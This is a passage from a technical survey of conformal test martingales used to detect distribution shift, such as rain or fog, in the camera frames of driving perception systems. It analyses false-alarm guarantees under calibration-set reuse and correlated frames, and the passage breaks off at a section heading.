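The method restarts at every frame, spreads the money over a growing list of betting functions, and learns from recent ranks which scores have become more common. To learn this, it divides the stream into short blocks and makes a histogram of the ranks in each one. In the next block, it reorders the possible ranks from least to most frequent in that histogram. The reordered ranks are still uniform on normal data, because the method fixes the order before the next observation arrives.

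The learning step would do nothing in a real monitor. The number of histogram bars depends on the eighth root of ln c, rounded down to a power of two, so there is only one bar until ln c reaches 256, a threshold of about 10¹¹¹. A single bar contains no information, so the order stays the same and the method bets only that scores will rise. It would miss fog that lowers them. The proof covers the limit as c and T grow without bound, and it doesn't establish that the method is fast at a threshold of 720,000.

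The simulations of Bhattacharyya and Ramdas test the restarts without the learning step. In streams whose mean rose by 1.2 standard deviations after 2,000 observations, the restarted method always detected the change, with a median delay of 34.5 observations. The plain martingale detected none of the changes within the next 10,000 observations. Both used the power bet with ε = 0.15, which typically loses about 65% of its wealth on each normal observation, compared with 18% at ε = 0.5. The restarts clearly help, but this aggressive bet makes the plain martingale look especially slow.

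Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that reducing an observation to a single score can't increase D and usually lowers it. Their main delay theorem, as printed, uses the divergence of the raw data for any fixed score. That can't be right for a score that the change doesn't affect, and they add the missing condition in their conclusion, which is that the score must preserve the information. Reconstruction error loses some of the information in an image, so the relevant D for a monitor that uses it is the divergence of its scores, which can be close to zero in fog.

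The theory also assumes that observations are independent and that their distribution changes once, suddenly, and then stays the same. In driving video, neighbouring frames are far from independent, and when rain grows steadily heavier, the distribution changes with every frame.

### How shifted frames enter the reference set

These guarantees rely on a growing reference set, which shifted frames gradually contaminate. How quickly this happens depends on how many normal frames the set already holds. Suppose that each rainy frame scores higher than 95% of the normal frames and that the rainy frames are in random order among themselves. With T normal frames and j rainy ones in the reference set, the average p-value of the next frame is about

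$$\frac{0.05\,T+0.5\,j}{T+j}.$$

With 2,040 normal frames, the average is only 0.054 after 17 rainy frames, but it reaches 0.275 once there are as many rainy frames as normal ones. With 100 normal frames, it is already 0.115 after 17 rainy frames.

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas give a general bound on how far the p-values of the first r observations after the change can differ from those computed with perfect knowledge of the old distribution. The difference is at most the sampling error of the T normal observations plus (2r + 1)/T. For 17 frames and a reference set of 2,040, the second term is 0.017. Because this term grows with r and shrinks with T, their theory requires the normal period to be long compared with the delay. In their simulations with 250 normal observations, the restarted method raised an alarm in only 28% of the streams.

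Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that once rainy frames dominate the reference set, the wealth from a fixed bet shrinks at the same average rate as on a normal drive. A plain martingale that misses the shift early on is therefore unlikely to detect it later, even if the rain continues for hours.

Better betting can't remove this limit entirely. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas show that for any fixed number T of observations before the change, a detector with at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, whatever the distribution, has little more than a 1% chance of ever detecting some changes. The stream differs from one that followed the new distribution from the start only in its first T observations. If the change is slight, those observations barely distinguish the two streams, and waiting longer adds no more of them.

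## What happens when one calibration set is reused for every frame

The driving monitors use a fixed calibration set, which keeps rainy frames out of the comparison group. Because every p-value is computed from this same set, the p-values depend on one another even if the frames are independent. Several driving papers nevertheless treat them as independent.

The dependence comes from chance in the choice of calibration images. If they include too few of the unusual scenes that occur in normal driving, normal frames will get p-values that are slightly too small for as long as the monitor uses that set. A normal drive that starts with small p-values is therefore more likely to have more of them later.

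### The exact law of the next rank

Once sorted, n calibration scores leave n + 1 slots for a new score: one above them all, one below them all and one between each pair of neighbours. The first normal frame is equally likely to land in any slot. Kuang and Xia, in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, derive the probabilities for every later frame. If $R_t$ is the slot of frame t and $N_{t-1,j}$ is the number of earlier frames in slot j, then on a normal drive

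$$P(R_t=j\mid R_1,\dots,R_{t-1})=\frac{1+N_{t-1,j}}{n+t}.$$

With nine calibration scores, the first frame's score has a 1/10 chance of being higher than all nine. If it is, the probability that the second frame's score is also higher than all nine rises from 1/10 to 2/11, and the probability that it lands in any given one of the nine lower positions falls from 1/10 to 1/11.

A short counting argument gives the same law. If all the calibration and driving scores so far are sorted into one list and there are no ties, the next normal frame is equally likely to fall into any of the n + t places in that list. A slot that already holds N earlier frames contains N + 1 of these places. A Pólya urn, in which one draws a ball and puts it back with another of the same colour, follows the same law.

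The first three normal frames all score higher than all nine calibration scores with probability 1/10 × 2/11 × 3/12, or 1/220. If the p-values were independent, the probability would be 1/1,000.

The law implies that any two p-values have a correlation of 1/(n + 2). For the braking monitor's 2,040 calibration images, that is about 0.0005, which is negligible over a ten-frame window. But the p-values of frames 1 and 72,000 are as strongly correlated as those of two neighbouring frames, so averaging over more frames can't remove the effect. On a long normal drive, the average p-value settles at a number that depends on the calibration set and is rarely exactly one half.

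### The false-alarm rate of one particular calibration set

The guarantee for a single frame is marginal, meaning it averages over all the calibration sets a developer might have drawn. The developer has only one such set, and the false-alarm rate with that set may be higher or lower than the average.

To find how much this rate varies, replace each score by the share of normal frames that score below it. Normal scores are then uniform between 0 and 1, and the n calibration scores cut this interval into n + 1 gaps. The width of a gap is the probability that a normal frame lands in that slot. A threshold of ε flags the top k slots, where k is ε(n + 1) rounded down, so the false-alarm rate is the total width of k gaps. Kuang and Xia's proof uses the fact that the gap widths follow a flat Dirichlet distribution, which makes every way of dividing the interval equally likely. The total width of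 k gaps then has a beta distribution:

$$\text{false-alarm rate}\sim\mathrm{Beta}(k,\;n+1-k).$$

For 2,040 images and a 1% threshold, k is 20. The average false alarm rate is 0.98%, but about 43% of calibration sets have a rate above 1%. At 20 frames a second, one set in twenty has a rate above 1.36%, or about 980 false alarms an hour, and one in twenty has a rate below 0.65%, or about 470 an hour. The difference lasts as long as the developer keeps the set, and recording more normal drives with the same monitor won't remove it.

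### How a bettor mistakes calibration error for a shift

For a given calibration set, independent normal frames produce p-values that are independent but not quite uniform. A martingale that learns the p-values' true distribution can therefore grow even when driving conditions have not changed.

Suppose the average p-value on normal frames differs from one half by μ. The best bet of the form 1 + η(p − ½) then increases log wealth by about 6μ² per frame. Since μ has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{12(n+2)}$, a typical error allows the bettor to reach a wealth of c after about

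$$2(n+2)\ln c$$

normal frames. With 2,040 images and a threshold of 100, this is about 19,000 frames, or 16 minutes of driving. A larger calibration set only delays the false alarm, in proportion to its size.

This calculation assumes that the bettor knows the size and direction of the error from the start, whereas the simple mixture over ε has to find a suitable bet first. If small p-values are too common by one standard deviation, which happens with about one calibration set in six, the mixture typically raises a false alarm after about half an hour. The fixed power bet with ε = 0.5 is barely affected, because it loses 0.193 in log wealth per normal frame and a typical calibration error changes this by only 0.011. False alarms are mainly a risk for adaptive bettors, because they can find bets small enough to gain wealth from a tiny error.

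At 20 frames a second, a calibration set of 2,040 images equals only 102 seconds of video. After that, a normal drive has supplied more normal frames than the calibration set contains. The bettor can then estimate the distribution of normal frames better than the calibration set represents it, and the difference between the two counts as evidence of a shift.

*Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales* (Shaer, Bar and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the problem with simulated normal data. An adaptive bettor that treated the ranks as independent exceeded its 5% limit on false alarms, most severely with small calibration sets but also with large ones. The simulation used 100 streams for each size, enough to show the large excesses but not to measure the small ones precisely.

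### A bet that pays for calibration error

Shaer and colleagues keep the calibration set fixed and charge the bettor for its possible error. They use the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits how far the proportions in a sample can stray from the true ones. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, every p-value is within

$$\epsilon_n=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

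of the value that an infinitely large calibration set would give. The payoff, apart from a tiny smoothing term, is

$$b(p)=1+C\bigl[\eta\,(p-\tfrac12)-|\eta|\,\epsilon_n\bigr],\qquad C=\frac{1}{\frac12+\epsilon_n}.$$

Here η is the size of the bet, and its sign gives the direction. An online learning rule adjusts it after every frame, starting from zero and staying between −½ and ½. Let p* be the p-value from an infinitely large calibration set, which averages one half on normal frames. Then

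$$\mathbb E\bigl[\eta(p-\tfrac12)-|\eta|\epsilon_n\bigr]=\mathbb E\bigl[\eta(p-p^*)\bigr]-|\eta|\epsilon_n\le 0,$$

because p and p* differ by at most $\epsilon_n$. The bet is therefore never favourable on a normal drive, and Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to α. Shaer and colleagues call the result a conditional conformal test martingale.

With 2,040 calibration images and δ = 0.1, the correction is small, since $\epsilon_n$ is 0.027. When every p-value is 0.05, the largest allowed bet takes 14 frames to reach a wealth of 100, compared with 13 without the correction. With 127 images, $\epsilon_n$ is 0.109 and the same bet takes 19 frames. These counts exclude the frames the learning rule needs to build up to that bet.

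Reusing one calibration set impairs the detection of weak shifts much more. Shaer and colleagues prove that an alarm will eventually come if the average p-value differs from one half by more than $\epsilon_n$. The delay grows roughly with the inverse square of the excess over $\epsilon_n$. A shift that lowers the average p-value to 0.45 changes it by 0.05. With 2,040 calibration images, only 0.023 of that change exceeds $\epsilon_n$, so the delay is almost five times as long as if the distribution of normal images were known exactly. With 127 images, the change does not exceed $\epsilon_n$, so the proof does not guarantee an alarm.

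In their image experiment, Shaer and colleagues scored each image by the entropy of a classifier's predictions, which is high when the classifier is unsure. The test streams were ImageNet photographs with 15 kinds of artificial corruption, such as blur and weather effects. The conditional martingale detected the corruptions faster than a martingale with a growing calibration set when the conditional martingale had at least 500 calibration images, but not when it had 100.

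The proof also doesn't cover tied scores. The theorem is supposed to hold for any distribution of normal scores, but p* averages one half only if ties have probability zero. When Kuang and Xia tested the method on fair coin flips with no shift, it raised a false alarm in all 5,000 runs, because two equally common scores get p-values of about 0.5 and 1, which average 0.75. Reconstruction errors rarely tie, but a developer who rounds or caps the scores would need to break ties at random.

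### Betting with the exact law

Kuang and Xia avoid the charge by comparing each rank with the probabilities from their own law. Let $\pi_{t,j}$ be the probability the law gives to slot j at frame t. Before seeing the frame, the bettor chooses a rival set of probabilities $q_{t,j}$, and the payoff is

$$E_t=\frac{q_{t,R_t}}{\pi_{t,R_t}}.$$

On a normal drive, the ratio $q_{t,j}/\pi_{t,j}$ at the observed rank $j$ has mean $\sum_j\pi_{t,j}\,(q_{t,j}/\pi_{t,j})=1$ given all earlier ranks. The product of these ratios across frames, called a predictive rank martingale, is a true martingale even though the ranks are dependent, because the probabilities $\pi_{t,j}$ are already conditioned on the earlier ranks.

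With thousands of slots, the bettor can't learn each probability separately. Kuang and Xia therefore give every slot a position u between 0 and 1 and choose a function h before monitoring begins. The payoff becomes

$$E_t=1+\lambda_t\Bigl[h(u_{R_t})-\sum_j\pi_{t,j}\,h(u_j)\Bigr],$$

where $\lambda_t$ is the size of the bet, at most 1 in either direction. The order version uses h(u) = u − ½ and detects scores that have risen or fallen. The dispersion version uses h(u) = |2u − 1| − ½ and detects scores that have moved towards the extremes or towards the middle. Averaging the two martingales covers both cases.

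The subtraction protects against calibration error. With nine calibration scores, the expected position of the first frame is 0.5. If that frame lands in the top slot, the expected position of the second rises to 0.545, so a second frame in the top slot, at position 1, exceeds its expected position by only 0.455.

The same adjustment also weakens the evidence after a real shift. If the shift is there from the start, the average surprise at frame t is proportional to

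$$\frac{n+1}{n+t}.$$

With 2,040 calibration images, the evidence has halved after about 102 seconds of rain. A growing calibration set dilutes it at almost the same rate. Fixing the set therefore doesn't remove the contamination problem from this method, because shifted frames still enter through the counts $N_{t-1,j}$.

Kuang and Xia compared the methods on simulated normal data with 1,000 calibration scores and a 5% limit on false alarms. The table shows how many observations after the change each method needed to detect it in 80% of 1,000 runs. The rises are in standard deviations, and "averaged" means the average of the order and dispersion martingales.

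| Change in the mean | Order | Averaged | Conditional conformal | Growing calibration set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise of 1 from the start | 24 | 27 | 30 | 37 |
| Rise of 2 from the start | 11 | 12 | 13 | 19 |
| Rise of 2 after about 200 observations | 27 | 27 | 34 | 38 |
| Rise of 2 after about 4,000 observations | 113 | 111 | 147 | 167 |
| Gradual rise of 0.015 per observation | 68 | 71 | 77 | 76 |

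The growing set does badly here, more likely because of the limit on bets than because of contamination. In the code behind this comparison, one observation can increase the wealth of the growing-set martingale by at most 25%, compared with about 43% for the conditional martingale and 50% for the order martingale. The theory would allow the growing-set martingale to bet four times as much. Contamination can hardly be the reason, because even after 37 shifted observations, fewer than 4% of the growing set's scores come from after the change.

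The exact law matters most when calibration data are scarce. In a test on small corrupted photographs with only 20 calibration images, the order martingale reached 80% detection after 28 observations, while the conditional martingale didn't reach it within 5,000. The conditional martingale's $\epsilon_n$ was about 0.30, so it could detect only a very large shift. With 50 calibration images, the order martingale needed 20 observations and the conditional martingale needed 94. A driving monitor with 2,040 calibration images should gain much less from the exact law.

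When the standard deviation rose from 1 to 1.5 and the mean stayed the same, the average p-value remained one half. The dispersion martingale detected nearly all of these changes within 1,000 observations, while the conditional martingale detected almost none.

### Restarting without tuning

Both methods lose wealth during a long normal drive. Shaer and colleagues reduce the loss by setting small bets to zero, but a developer has to choose the cut-off, and a good value depends on how long the normal period lasts. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, October 2026) removes this and the other tuning settings, so the developer chooses only α and δ.

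The charged bet can be treated as an investment. The bettor can hold cash, which never changes in value, or buy either of two assets. One pays what the largest upward bet would pay, and the other pays what the largest downward bet would pay. A bet of size 0.3, for example, puts 30% of the wealth into one asset and leaves 70% in cash. The charge is then part of each asset's return, so the bettor can use a method from finance called a universal portfolio. It averages over every fixed division of the money and gives more weight to divisions that have earned more. After m frames, its log wealth is at most ln(2m + 1) below that of the best fixed division.

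The method starts a new universal portfolio at every frame with a share of the initial wealth, as in the restart mixture of Bhattacharyya and Ramdas. This greatly shortens the delay in detecting late shifts. When the mean rose by one standard deviation, the conditional martingale had a median delay of 24 observations if the change was immediate and 216 if it came after 4,000 normal observations. For the later change, the restarted method reached 90% detection within 72 observations, while the conditional martingale needed 245. In a test with 1,000 calibration images, where corrupted photographs followed 8,000 clean ones, the median delay was 51 for the restarted method and 245 for the conditional martingale.

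Neither paper compares predictive rank martingales with the restarted method. The available results suggest that restarting matters more for a late shift, since the exact law shortened the conditional martingale's delay by only 23% after about 4,000 normal observations. A developer could combine the two ideas. A predictive rank martingale's bets are fair from any starting frame, so it can also be restarted with shares of the initial wealth.

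The drawback is the amount of computation. A predictive rank martingale needs only a few running totals per frame. The restarted portfolio, computed directly, updates about t²/2 coefficients at frame t, or 2.6 billion per frame by the end of an hour's drive. Liu and colleagues found an exact method that reduces the total time for T frames from order T³ to order T² ln T, and it was 5.7 times faster for 12,000 frames, or ten minutes of video. Its memory use still grows with T², so an hour of driving would require 36 times as much memory as ten minutes.

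### What each guarantee covers

A carmaker would probably build one calibration set and install it in every car. Predictive rank martingales have a marginal guarantee, which means that with α = 1%, the chance of a false alarm on a normal drive is at most 1% when averaged over possible calibration sets. A particular set could have a much higher rate, and every car in the fleet would then have that higher rate on every normal drive.

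The conditional martingale and its restarted version have a calibration-conditional guarantee. With α = 1% and δ = 10%, there is at least a 90% chance that the installed set keeps the false-alarm probability at or below 1% per drive. This suits a fleet better, but it allows anything to happen with the remaining sets. Averaged over all sets, the bound is

$$\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,\delta .$$

Shaer and colleagues used α = 5% and δ = 10% in their simulations, which gives a marginal bound of 14.5%. Kuang and Xia point out that no choice of α could bring it down to 5% with that δ. This is a valid criticism of the settings, but a developer with enough images can lower the bound with only a small increase in $\epsilon_n$. Setting both α and δ to 0.5% gives a marginal bound just under 1%, and with 2,040 images $\epsilon_n$ rises from 0.027 to 0.038.

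The conversion also works in the other direction. If a predictive rank martingale raises its alarm at a wealth of 1,000 instead of 100, its average false-alarm probability is at most 0.1%. At most a tenth of calibration sets can then have a false-alarm probability above 1%, since otherwise the average would exceed 0.1%. This matches the conditional martingale's guarantee with α = 1% and δ = 10%, but wealth must grow ten times as large to trigger an alarm.

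A useful detector can't guarantee a false-alarm limit for every calibration set. Suppose the calibration images show light rain and the car then drives in heavy rain. The images could, by an extraordinary coincidence, have come from a distribution that consists almost entirely of heavy rain. The drive would then be normal, and any alarm would be false. Kuang and Xia use this argument to prove that a detector with a false-alarm limit of α for every calibration set and every distribution can detect any shift with probability at most α. The conditional martingale avoids this limitation because its guarantee can fail for a fraction δ of calibration sets.

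### The power ceiling

A detector with a fixed calibration set is limited in what it can detect, even if its guarantee is only marginal. Its only information about normal frames comes from the n calibration images, and a longer drive in the rain adds nothing to that. The same limit applies when a change follows a short normal period.

For scores that follow a normal distribution and shift by μ standard deviations at the start of the drive, Kuang and Xia prove that

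$$P(\text{alarm ever})\le\Phi\bigl(\sqrt n\,|\mu|-z_\alpha\bigr),$$

where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution and $z_\alpha$ is the value it exceeds with probability α, or 2.33 for 1%. With 127 calibration images and a shift of 0.1 standard deviations, no method can raise an alarm with a probability above about 11.5%, however long the drive. With 2,040 images the ceiling is 98.6%, but for a shift of 0.05 it falls to 47%. Large shifts are hardly affected, since a shift of half a standard deviation has a ceiling above 99.9% even with 127 images.

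Shaer and colleagues' proof of certain detection is consistent with this ceiling because it applies only to calibration sets for which the average p-value moves by more than $\epsilon_n$, while the ceiling is an average over all sets. With 2,040 images and δ = 0.1, the shift must be at least roughly 0.1 standard deviations to meet that condition. A method can raise the ceiling by learning from normal frames earlier in the drive. A predictive rank martingale does this through its counts, but the conditional martingale's correction stays the same however many normal frames it processes.

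### The remaining assumption

All three methods assume that the calibration images and the frames of a normal drive are independent. One of Shaer and colleagues' experiments suggests what happens when they are not. Each value in their stream was 0.7 times the previous one plus random noise. The stream had the same mean as the calibration data, but a standard deviation of 1.4 instead of 1. The conditional martingale detected the change faster than the other methods in the comparison. But it almost never raised an alarm when Kuang and Xia tested it on independent values with the same mean and a standard deviation of 1.5, so the correlation probably set off the alarm in Shaer and colleagues' experiment. Correlation produces long runs of p-values on the same side of one half, and so do consecutive frames of an ordinary drive.

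## What correlation between neighbouring frames does to the guarantee

A conformal martingale tests whether a stream is exchangeable, and ordinary video isn't, because each frame closely resembles the one before it. A monitor may therefore be correct to reject exchangeability and raise an alarm on a drive where the weather, the light and the road all match the training data. A driver would count any such alarm as false, but *WATCH* (2025), a paper on monitoring deployed AI models, defines a false alarm as one that occurs while exchangeability holds, and Ville's inequality limits only those.

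The correlation between neighbouring frames is much stronger than the correlation from sharing a calibration set, because two frames recorded a twentieth of a second apart can have almost the same p-value.

### A car at a red light

Suppose a car stops at a red light and nothing in view moves. The next ten frames are identical, so they share one p-value, p. The power martingale with ε = 0.5 starts at 1 and reaches 100 within these ten frames if

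$$\left(\frac{0.5}{\sqrt p}\right)^{10}\ge 100,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p\le 0.25\times100^{-1/5}\approx 0.0995 .$$

If the car is stopped and every frame has the same p-value, a value below about 0.1 raises a false alarm within half a second. A uniform p-value is that small about 10% of the time, so the chance of a false alarm is about 10% instead of 1%. A 30-second stop raises it to almost 25%, because the martingale grows whenever the p-value is below 0.25. The simple mixture over ε raises an alarm within ten frames if p is below about 0.083, and its false-alarm probability approaches 37% during a very long stop.

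Each of these p-values is valid by itself, but the martingale proof also requires each bet to be fair given the earlier p-values, and here it is not. If the first of two identical frames has a p-value of 0.05, the second is certain to multiply the wealth by 2.24. With 2,040 calibration images, the expected wealth is about 2.05 after two identical frames and more than 17 billion after ten. Almost all of the latter comes from the rare stops where p takes its smallest possible value.

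Moving traffic is less extreme. As a rough model, suppose that each image lasts for m frames and an unrelated one then replaces it. At the end of each image, the monitor's wealth equals the mth power of the wealth of a bettor who bets only once per image. That bettor's game is fair, so Ville's inequality gives

$$P(\text{wealth ever reaches } c)\le c^{-1/m}.$$

For the power bet with ε = 0.5, the exact probability on an endless normal drive is half this limit. The table shows both values for an alarm threshold of 100, and the threshold that would bring the limit back to 1%.

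| Frames per image | Limit | Exact probability | Threshold for a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.5% | 100 |
| 2 | 10% | 5% | 10⁴ |
| 5 | 40% | 20% | 10¹⁰ |
| 10 | 63% | 32% | 10²⁰ |

In *The Premise Is the Problem*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of correlation in a simulation of forecasting errors. Each score summed up the errors over 96 time steps. The process that generated the data never changed, so with a 5% limit on false alarms, the martingale should have raised an alarm in at most about three of the 60 simulated streams. It did so in two or three when every score used fresh errors, but in 58 or 59 when consecutive scores shared 95 of their 96 time steps. A fixed calibration set can't explain the extra alarms, because the test ranked each score among all the earlier ones.

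Milder correlation can be harmless. In another simulation by Han and colleagues, a standard test found correlation over time in 58 of 60 streams, but the monitor raised an alarm in only two.

### Ten reconstructions of one frame

The two monitors of Cai and Koutsoukos accumulate p-values in different ways. For each frame, the autoencoder monitor draws N reconstructions, typically ten, and computes a p-value from each one's error. It multiplies the bets on these p-values and averages over ε to get a value M for the frame. A CUSUM then adds up the evidence from successive frames:

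$$S_t=\max\{0,\;S_{t-1}+\ln M_{t-1}-\delta\}.$$

The constant δ keeps S low on normal drives, and the detector raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold τ. The printed algorithm adds M, but the experiments use its logarithm because M can become very large.

Cai and Koutsoukos argue that the reconstructions are exchangeable and that their p-values are therefore independent and uniform, and *Detection of Dataset Shifts in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems using Variational Autoencoder* repeats the argument. The reconstructions are exchangeable with one another, and independent given the frame. But the martingale requires their scores to be exchangeable with the calibration scores, which come from different images, whereas ten scores from the same frame are correlated.

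If the random differences between reconstructions are small compared with the differences between frames, the ten p-values are almost equal, as at the red light. M then exceeds 100 on about 8% of normal frames. With δ = 6, one of the published settings, S rises whenever the shared p-value is below about 0.066. A frame stranger than all 2,040 calibration images adds about 38 to S, even with the corrected p-value formula. Five such frames in a row, a quarter of a second of video, would push S above the published threshold of 156.

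The published thresholds and false alarm counts cast doubt on the claim of independence. One setting used five reconstructions and a threshold τ of 42. If all the p-values had been independent and uniform, the monitor would have run for an average of at least e⁴² frames, or more than two billion years of video, before a false alarm. But it raised false alarms in two of 108 normal runs. Correlation is a likely cause, although p-values of zero from the uncorrected formula could also have produced them.

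Two simple changes would each fix the problem within a frame. The monitor could average the ten reconstruction errors and rank the average, as long as it does the same for every calibration image. Or it could average the ten payoffs instead of multiplying them, since an average of quantities with mean 1 also has mean 1, however strongly they depend on one another. Either way, the monitor would make only one fair bet per frame, but successive frames would still be correlated.

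### A sliding window of frames

The SVDD monitor computes only one score per frame, so it applies the simple mixture to the p-values of the last N frames. It raises an alarm when the logarithm of the result exceeds a threshold, and it does not use CUSUM. Here Cai and Koutsoukos concede that the frames are correlated and that nothing guarantees the p-values are independent. They also expect that without a window, the statistic would keep growing even on in-distribution frames.

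They justify the window by assuming that the frames in it are exchangeable. This requires the camera to capture frames much faster than the scene changes, so that neighbouring frames differ mainly by random noise. But the frames are then exchangeable only with one another. Ten identical frames, as in the red-light case, satisfy the assumption because reordering them changes nothing. The martingale proof requires the ten frames and the 2,040 calibration images to be exchangeable as one collection. They aren't, because the ten near-copies occur together, whereas most reorderings would scatter them among the calibration images. A faster camera therefore weakens the false-alarm guarantee, even though it makes the assumption about the window more accurate.

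With a window of ten frames and a threshold of 12, one of the published settings, identical frames trigger an alarm if their p-value is below about 0.026. A short stop would therefore have about a 2.6% chance of causing a false alarm. If the p-values were independent and uniform, the chance of a false alarm in any one window would be at most e⁻¹², or about six in a million.

Ramakrishna and colleagues made the same assumption for a window of 20 frames, and justified the fixed length by the constant speed of their simulated car. Constant speed may keep the amount of change between frames steady, but it doesn't make the frames independent. Frames from a car stopped at a light, for example, are strongly correlated even though the car's speed is constant.

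In *Selective Classification of Sequential Data Using Inductive Conformal Prediction*, Boursinos and Koutsoukos (2022) acknowledge that correlation over time can break conformal error guarantees. They use multiple-testing methods to combine the p-values from successive views of a traffic sign, and report that this can restore the correct error rates on a set of German road signs.

Some rules for combining p-values remain valid under any form of dependence. For ten p-values, one such rule takes ten times the smallest, and another takes twice the average. Because these rules must hold even when all ten frames are identical, they can't treat the p-values as independent evidence. If every p-value is 0.05, the rules give 0.5 and 0.1, which is weaker evidence than the 0.05 from a single frame.

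### What survives for a single p-value

A single p-value tolerates correlation much better than a product of bets does. It only needs the calibration scores to represent the normal range of scores, and a long enough recording can provide that even if neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Oliveira, Orenstein and colleagues (2022), in *Split Conformal Prediction for Dependent Data*, proved that the usual guarantee holds approximately for stationary data, whose statistical behaviour doesn't change over time, if distant observations are almost independent. Barber and Pananjady (2025), in *Predictive inference for time series*, found a sharper bound. For a score that uses a frame and the L frames before it, their result implies

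$$P(p\le\varepsilon)\le\varepsilon+\min_{\tau}\left\{\frac{\tau+L}{n-L+1}+2\beta(\tau)\right\}.$$

Here n is the number of consecutive calibration frames recorded just before the new one. The coefficient β(τ) measures how strongly the frames after a gap of τ frames depend on those before it, and it is zero if they are independent. A wider gap reduces this dependence but increases the first term. The proof removes blocks of τ scores from the sequence and uses the fact that this moves the alarm threshold only slightly.

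Suppose the calibration set consists of 2,040 consecutive frames, L is zero, and frames five seconds apart are practically independent. The extra term is then about 100/2,041, or 4.9%. This might be tolerable for a prediction interval that should cover the right answer 90% of the time, but it allows a false-alarm probability of almost 6% for an alarm with a 1% threshold. Reducing the extra term to 0.1% would take about 100,000 frames, or 83 minutes of video. No general bound could be much tighter, because Barber and Pananjady construct stationary series whose error probability exceeds the nominal level by almost a quarter of the extra term.

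Calibrating on separate drives doesn't remove the problem if there are too few of them. Suppose the 2,040 images come from ten drives and the scores barely vary within each drive. The calibration set is then only about as useful as ten independent images. A frame from a new normal drive has about a 1 in 11 chance of scoring higher than all the calibration images, so a 1% threshold would flag about 9% of such frames.

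*Conformal Coverage for Time Series* (Zhai, Cheng and Wu, 2026) replaces the condition on β with a measure of how long one random disturbance keeps affecting later scores. This covers some series that fail the usual conditions. But the most general form of the bound is of little use for rare alarms, because at a 1% threshold it applies only with more than a million calibration scores, even if the frames are independent.

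More useful for a driving monitor is their analysis of how much the share of flagged frames varies over a whole recording. With n calibration frames followed by m test frames, its standard error is approximately

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac1n+\frac1m},$$

where σ grows with the correlation between flags. Zhai and colleagues estimate σ by dividing the calibration recording into blocks and comparing the share of flagged frames in each. With 2,040 calibration frames and an hour of independent test frames, the standard error at a 1% threshold is about 0.22 percentage points. If the monitor flagged 2% of the frames in that hour, the result would be 4.5 standard errors above the expected 1%. But if both recordings consisted of runs of ten identical frames, the standard error would be about 0.71 points and the same result only 1.4 standard errors above. A developer who ignored the correlation would be far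 too confident that conditions had changed.

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) concludes that weak dependence does little harm in a stationary series and that non-stationarity is the main problem. Driving has non-stationarity as well as dependence, since the normal range of scores may change as the car in the braking example approaches the obstacle.

None of these results covers a product of bets. They cannot be extended to one, because in the red-light example every p-value is uniform and the wealth still grows. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* accordingly limits the guarantee of its restart mixture to conditionally valid inputs, which for p-values means that each is valid given the earlier ones. Theory for dependent data rarely establishes conditional validity. *A Kernel Nonconformity Score for Multivariate Conformal Prediction* (2026) proves an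 average guarantee for correlated series, but notes that the argument for a conditional guarantee fails when the inputs include past values, because these are correlated with the next error.

### Spacing frames apart

The simplest remedy is to bet only on every mth frame. If each image lasts for ten frames, using one frame in ten restores the 1% limit at a threshold of 100. When every p-value after a shift is 0.05, the monitor needs six of these frames, so the alarm comes after 51 to 60 frames of video. Betting on every frame with a threshold of 10²⁰ would take 58 frames. Skipping frames therefore adds almost no delay compared with a threshold that accounts for the correlation. But the delay is still up to three seconds, during which the car in the braking example would cover about 80 of the available 100 m.

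Han and colleagues also tested spacing out the scores. Using scores 96 steps apart restored the guarantee in the simulation with overlapping errors. On real data such as electricity use and road traffic, it reduced the share of replays with an alarm from 63% to 3% under one way of supplying the data and from 67% to 4% under the other. They present the real-data result as descriptive because it doesn't prove that the spaced scores were exchangeable.

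Frames may never become completely independent, and small amounts of dependence add up over a drive. If the monitor uses K frames, each separated by a gap of τ, the probability of a false alarm is at most

$$\alpha+(K-1)\,\beta(\tau).$$

At one frame per second for an hour, β would have to be below about three in a million to add no more than 1%. This bound also grows with the length of the drive, so it isn't anytime-valid. The monitor would still need a separate correction for its shared calibration set.

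Sampling frames at a fixed time interval doesn't solve the red-light problem either. At one frame per second, a 30-second stop still produces 30 copies of the same image, and the power martingale has about an 18% chance of raising a false alarm. The developer could instead space the frames by distance travelled and choose the calibration frames in the same way. The monitor would then collect no evidence while the car was stopped, even if heavy rain began.

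### Scoring surprise given the past

A monitor could also predict each frame, or its score, from the preceding ones and rank the prediction error. If the prediction uses all the information in the past, the remaining errors are independent. Zhai and colleagues give an example in which the observations have very long memory, but the predictor removes it, leaving independent errors. *Distributional Conformal Prediction for Markov Processes* (2026) studies series in which the future depends on the past only through the present. It proves that its prediction intervals become valid given the past as the recording grows, but this doesn't guarantee validity for a recording of fixed length.

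The drawback is that a lasting shift soon stops being surprising. Suppose that the score on normal frames has a standard deviation of 1 and follows

$$a_t=0.9\,a_{t-1}+e_t,$$

where the errors e are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.44. If sudden rain raises the average score by 2, the first error is about 4.6 of its own standard deviations above normal on average. Every later one is only about 0.46 above. If the rain builds up steadily over 100 frames, the average error never exceeds half a standard deviation. A more flexible predictor might work equally well in heavy rain, and then nothing would look surprising after the first few frames. The braking network would still be operating in conditions it had never seen.

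An imperfect predictor also leaves some correlation. Barber and Pananjady point out that scores computed from past observations need not be exchangeable even when the observations are. If the score is the difference between a frame and the one before it, for example, a single strange frame raises two scores in a row. On real data, Han and colleagues used the forecast errors of three pretrained models as scores. These scores set off the classical martingale in all 180 replays, whereas exchangeable scores would have set it off in about nine at most. Some of these data may have contained real shifts, but the large effect of spacing suggests that correlation caused many of the alarms.

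### Setting thresholds on whole drives

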